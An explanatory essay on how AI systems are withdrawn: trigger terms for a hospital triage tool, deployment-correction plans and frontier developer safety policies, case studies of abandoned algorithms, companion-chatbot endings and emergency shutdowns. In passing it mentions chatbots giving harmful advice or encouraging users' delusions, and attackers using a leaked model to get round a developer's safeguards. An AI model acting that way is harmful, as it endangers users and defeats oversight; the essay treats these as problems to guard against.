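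Saparning also proposes that a system lose its authorisation automatically when its scores fall too low. This could be dangerous in an emergency department, where a certificate might lapse in the middle of a night shift. Revocation should normally take effect on a date that gives the hospital time to switch, and immediately only if keeping the tool in use is more dangerous than removing it suddenly.

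Written triggers can be used without certificates. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write down, before releasing an advanced model, the claims on which their case for its safety rests. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to the government within 24 hours. The hospital's managers could similarly have written that they were buying the tool because it ranked older patients at least as well as the nurses did. The nurses' handful of cases would then have weakened that claim, and the managers would have had to investigate without waiting for proof of harm.

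### Triggers for the triage tool

The hospital could have written the following terms into a one-year contract. The figures are invented. As in the earlier examples, the hospital has about 100 urgent older patients a month, and nurses working alone used to rank 40 in 1,000 too low.

| What the hospital checks | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients over 70 whom the tool ranked too low, counted every six months | More than 24 in 600 | The tool stops ranking patients over 70 |
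| Deaths and transfers to intensive care after a low ranking | An independent doctor thinks the ranking contributed to one | Nurses check every low ranking while the hospital reviews the case |
| The same | A second such case within three months | The hospital suspends the tool |
| Average wait for urgent patients of all ages, over the year | Less than five minutes shorter than before the tool | The contract ends |
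| The six-monthly count itself | More than 30 days late | The hospital suspends the tool until the count is complete |

The limit of 24 in 600 is the same as the nurses' old rate. If the tool's true rate of ranking too low is 30 in 1,000, chance alone will put it over the limit in about 7% of six-month periods. With a monthly limit of 4 in 100, which is the same rate, the tool would exceed the limit in about 18% of months, or roughly twice a year, and managers would soon learn to ignore the alarm. If the tool became much worse and ranked 60 in 1,000 too low, the six-month count would have about a 98% chance of exceeding the limit, but perhaps only after several months of harm. The triggers for individual deaths and transfers are meant to catch some of those failures sooner. Without the deadline in the last row, managers could avoid the main trigger by never counting.

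### How triggers can fail

Anyone who knows the triggers can game them. The vendor could make the tool rank almost everyone over 70 as urgent, which would keep the count low while younger patients waited longer. Saparning links this problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it, and suggests requiring systems to meet several minimums at once. The hospital's check on waits for patients of all ages serves the same purpose. A doctor with no stake in the tool should also decide which rankings were too low, since the managers could otherwise change the count by redefining "too low".

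People can also ignore a trigger. If the count reaches 26, the managers may blame an unusual winter, and they may be right. Medical trials reduce this problem by involving outsiders. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how researchers who find that a volunteer has fallen ill must tell the company running the trial, which must tell the regulator and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board can pause the trial. The board then investigates and recommends whether to restart. The hospital could require managers who want to override a trigger to get an outside doctor's agreement and publish their reasons. The managers could also apply a test that Wilkinson and colleagues call peer review, which is to consider whether managers at other hospitals would stop using the tool on the same evidence.

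Another objection is that short approval terms deter useful investment. Suppose the tool costs 120 to install and brings a benefit of 8 a month. A one-year approval then brings a benefit of 96, which doesn't cover the cost. If there is a 70% chance of renewal for a second year, the expected benefit is 96 + 0.7 × 96, or about 163, and the tool is worth buying. If renewal depends on politics and the chance is only 20%, the expected benefit is about 115, which is less than the cost, so the hospital should turn down a good tool.

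The chance of renewal matters as much as the length of the term. A regulator can make renewal more predictable by publishing its criteria, and can offer longer terms as the evidence improves. A vendor with a good tool then has little reason to worry about a short first term. A short term can even encourage hospitals to try a tool they would otherwise refuse for fear of being stuck with it.

### An early plan for advanced models

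O'Brien and colleagues wrote their paper for developers of the most advanced AI models, when there was very little public work on what to do if a released model proved dangerous. Their plan covers only hosted models. Under it, a developer could block certain users, limit how often people use a model, remove some of its abilities, forbid some uses, or shut it down. For example, if someone used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the developer might keep it running only for customers whose safety depended on it. Everyone else would go back to the previous model until the developer had fixed the problem.

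Most of the work comes before any emergency, when the developer has to choose which events will trigger a restriction, decide who can act on them, and reserve in its contracts the right to restrict the model. It then has to monitor the model, carry out any restriction, and restore service safely. O'Brien and colleagues recommend putting one team in charge, perhaps modelled on the round-the-clock centres that respond to cyberattacks.

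O'Brien and colleagues also explain why a company might not use a withdrawal plan. A shutdown costs money and damages the company's reputation, and customers may move to a less careful competitor. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours for posting toxic messages, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. The researchers feared that companies would be less willing to withdraw models that many products depended on.

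### What developers now promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. METR describes the deployment conditions as a commitment to stop deploying a model if a dangerous ability emerges before suitable safeguards are in place, which seems to be mainly a promise to withhold models.

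OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, is also clearer about withholding models than about withdrawing them. The company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. When it deploys a model, it records why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that reasoning. Those conditions could work as triggers for withdrawal, but the sections on safeguards and incidents commit OpenAI to investigating and containing problems without specifying when it would withdraw a released model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes OpenAI as having escalation thresholds and on-call staff for AI incidents. Outsiders can hold a company to such thresholds only if it publishes them. The same document found no information about a framework for reporting serious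 incidents at Google DeepMind.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", although it has made some commitments that apply if competitors do the same. An earlier version committed the company to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable whatever others did. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

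This argument has some force for withdrawals too, since removing one model protects few people from criminals who can use a rival model instead. The argument is much weaker when a model harms its own users, for instance by encouraging their delusions, because those users would be safer without the model unless they switched to something equally bad.

### How withdrawals have come about

Where nobody has agreed on terms, a withdrawal often depends on outsiders who notice a problem and make it public. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns, 16 of them outside the United States, over systems ranging from chatbots to tools for policing, hiring and welfare. They identified six phases, which can overlap, repeat or be missing. People discover a system or the harm it does (discovery), investigate it (diagnosis), publicise what they find (dissemination) and argue with the system's owners (dialogue).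 Someone then decides whether to repair or abandon the system (decision). In the "death" phase, the organisation moves away from the system while the people it harmed seek redress.

The public may not learn about a system until long after its first use, as in Pittsburgh, which tried out a crime prediction algorithm for more than a year before the public knew. People who can't test a system themselves also have difficulty finding out what is wrong with it. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients. Publicity can then lead an organisation to act quickly. Oregon had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted child abuse, and decided to stop it two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. Some organisations deny the problem first. When a user reported harmful advice from a chatbot run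 by the US National Eating Disorders Association, an executive accused her of lying and later retracted the accusation.

Most of the organisations that gave up a system did so by choice. Courts and regulators forced others to stop, but this took much longer, often years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case and over $40,000 on experts. Organisations withdrew consumer products sooner than systems they used on people who might not know about them, and a chatbot was easier to abandon than an algorithm built into a bureaucracy.

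Johnson and colleagues also found that highly visible criticism was more likely to get a timely response. This may partly reflect their choice of well-documented cases, since a quiet withdrawal leaves few public records. If the finding is right, relying on outside pressure disadvantages people who can't tell that a system has harmed them. A user can post a screenshot of a chatbot's bad advice, but a patient whom a triage tool ranked too low sees only a long wait. Hospitals should therefore publish both their triggers for withdrawal and their results.

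### An orderly removal

Once an organisation has decided to withdraw a system, it should tell users the date, the reason and what will replace it, with enough notice for them to prepare. GPT-4o's users got two weeks, which may be enough to save some conversations, but a hospital may need months to replace a triage tool and retrain its staff.

The replacement has to work on the day the system is withdrawn. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and their safety-critical customers agree on a fallback in their contracts, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. Johnson and colleagues describe officials who had no fallback when courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people's eligibility for care, and who scrambled to find another process, such as training human assessors. The first hospital could test its fallback by running one shift a month without the tool,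 which would also keep the nurses in practice.

Users should be able to take their data with them. For a chatbot, this means conversations and saved instructions in a format that other software can read. For the triage tool, it means every ranking, with its time and software version. The hospital will need these records to find patients whom the tool ranked too low, so it should get them before the vendor closes its servers or deletes the model. Users of AI companions may prefer to have their conversations deleted, and the provider should also offer that option.

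Users who are attached to an AI system need a different kind of help. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, no major companion platform has deliberately designed an ending for its users. After a 14-year-old user killed himself, the companion platform Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended chat. Poonsiriwong and colleagues support the ban but report that several users experienced it as "absolute hell". They have designed prototype companions that prepare people for an ending. One is a cloud that users know from the start has a limited lifespan. Others keep role-play clearly fictional or help users practise skills for human relationships. The prototypes are meant to prompt discussion and don't show whether such endings would reduce grief.

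The provider of the widower's chatbot can no longer give it a lifespan from the start, but can still handle its withdrawal better. Poonsiriwong and colleagues draw on a model of grief in which people alternate between facing a loss and getting on with their changed lives. Saved conversations could help him face the loss, and an introduction to a local bereavement group could help him get on with his life. He should also be able to choose when to have his last conversation before the final date.

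### When there is no time

If the triage tool starts putting patients with chest pain at the bottom of the queue on a Saturday night, the hospital can't wait for its managers to meet. O'Brien and colleagues describe the Andon cord, which any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop production. Amazon has a version that lets customer-service staff remove a defective product from sale. The nurse in charge should likewise be able to switch off the triage tool, and the managers can review the decision on Monday. If the alarm was false, the department will have spent two nights working without the tool, which it already practises every month.

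A provider may have to withdraw a model even faster, and from all users at once. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company whose safeguards start to fail because attackers are using another developer's leaked model to get round them. The company considers keeping its model available to trusted customers, but the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it removes all access. It gives priority to helping safety-critical customers switch to their fallbacks, informs the authorities, and restores the model only after testing the repair.

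In an emergency, the provider can postpone its other duties, but it still has to carry them out. Within hours, it should explain why it acted and set a date for its next decision. Nobody did this for Anthropic's customers in June. The provider can let people retrieve their data once that is safe, and support users who were attached to the system after the shutdown instead of before it.

### What remains afterwards

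Suppose the hospital removes the tool after an audit finds that it ranked 45 in 1,000 urgent older patients too low. If the hospital sees 100 such patients a month, that is 54 people in a year. The hospital should identify them, tell them or their families, and check whether any of them still need treatment.

Johnson and colleagues found that most owners of abandoned systems did not reconsider the decisions those systems had made. UK exam boards were an exception. After protests, they replaced every algorithm-assigned grade with one based on teachers' assessments. Compensation has also been uneven. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care had been severely cut by its algorithm, but hundreds of others in a similar position got nothing.

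Frimpong proposes a protocol for dealing with AI debris. The organisation first records why it is withdrawing the system and preserves the system's outputs and logs. It then compares its working procedures from before and after the withdrawal. In the emergency department, nurses might still send patients with vague complaints to a side room that the hospital set up for patients the tool ranked low. The hospital should also test whether the nurses can still rank patients well without the tool.

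Responsibility is harder to settle. The vendor may blame how the hospital used the tool, while the hospital blames the software. Frimpong wants the organisation to name an officer who is responsible for the remaining problems, but acknowledges that this would require it to produce evidence that others could use against it. Organisations with the least to hide would be the most likely to volunteer. Frimpong therefore thinks that regulators or large customers would have to require the protocol, and that honest reports need some legal protection, as they have in aviation. That protection should not stop injured patients from claiming compensation.

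The findings also need to reach other users of the same product. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, the company behind it renamed itself Geolitica, and another policing company later acquired some of its technology. If the first hospital does not share its audit, the vendor can keep offering the same triage tool to the second.
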